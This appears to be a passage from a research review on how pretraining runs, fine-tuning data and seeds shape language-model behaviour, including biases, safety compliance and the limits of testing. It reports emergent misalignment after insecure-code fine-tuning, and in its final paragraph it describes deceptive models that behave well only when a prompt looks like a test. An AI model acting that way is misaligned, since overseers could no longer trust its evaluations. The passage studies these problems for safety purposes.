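*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compares the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in a swap experiment. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections with three seeds, then measured 32 cognitive biases. They tested for anchoring, for example, by asking how much the model would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%.

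The resulting models grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean tighter groups. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. However, the groups are loose. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so the experiment can't show which part of pretraining matters. Some biases also ranged from nearly zero to much higher values depending on the fine-tuning seed.

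Separate runs of the same pretraining pipeline can also have different lasting effects on a model's behavior. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues found that which requests a model refused depended more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe, in models of up to a billion parameters. Yang and Park extended their work on city maps to real language models by training a weak Pythia run to imitate a strong run's internal activations. At 160 million parameters, the weak run then scored 0.403 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.256 when it was trained to imitate its own activations. The transfer worked only from the deeper layers.

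The fine-tuning seed also adds variation, even when the data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) removed anything about safety from two general question-and-answer datasets, then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

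Every combination made the models comply with more unsafe requests on average, so the increase seems dependable for these pipelines, but its size was less consistent. In the most extreme case, versions of the Llama model that differed only in the seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Random sampling of the answers explains part of the gap. Even if the model had the same 78% chance of complying with every request, the highest and lowest results from five tests of one unchanged model would typically differ by about 4.6 points. The rest could come from the seed, though an extreme case chosen from many comparisons will tend to exaggerate the seed's effect.

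### Larger models and larger corpora

Separately trained large models disagree with each other less than small ones do, at least on text like their training data, so a single large model may be more typical of the models its training pipeline produces. But large models can also converge on an unwanted rule. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with insecure code, the only two open models that became misaligned with every seed had over 200 billion parameters each, and across 13 models the correlation between the number of parameters and the size of the effect was 0.67.

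A larger training corpus leaves fewer kinds of prompt unprecedented. Suppose a class of prompts makes up one position in 10^15. A corpus of ten trillion tokens has a 1% chance of containing an example, while one a hundred times larger would contain one on average. More varied data can also help a model learn a rule that extends to prompts absent from its training data, as it did for the models Qin and colleagues trained to form questions.

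Some prompts describe events or software that did not exist when the developer collected the corpus, and attackers search for unusual inputs. A corpus can also cover two subjects thoroughly without relating them. Yang and Park pretrained some of their models on statements about cities in the Americas and statements about cities elsewhere, but on none that involved both groups. These models saw plenty of data about each group, yet after fine-tuning none of them scored above 20% on questions that mixed the two. Adding mixed statements after pretraining did not fix this.

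### Testing the model itself

Someone who wants to know how a particular model answers a prompt can give it the prompt. The answer is better evidence about that model than anything learned from other training runs, and getting it doesn't require a theory of what the model has learned. This solves much of the problem of predicting the model's answers to prompts that a developer can anticipate.

One trial is not always enough, because chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 10% of the time, five trials will miss it 59% of the time. Fraser and colleagues ran the same test on the same model five times and found that the results varied, and they tended to vary more after fine-tuning.

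Developers also can't try every prompt. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles ten million such prompts a day could still produce 3,000 failures. The tests set no limit on the failure rate for kinds of prompts that the testers did not think of.

The result also depends on how the testers score the answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and with the model that judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers re-score identical answers with a different judge or threshold.

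Hubinger and colleagues argue that deceptive models pose a harder problem, because such a model might behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, or give a bad answer on the chance that nobody will check it. They therefore prefer to prevent deceptive models from arising, and to verify this by inspecting the model's internal workings. In a limited example of such inspection, Wang and colleagues found that the activity of the toxic component separated their misaligned models from the aligned ones, and sometimes rose before the models' sampled answers showed any misalignment. But they found the component by studying models already known to misbehave, so it may not reveal kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.
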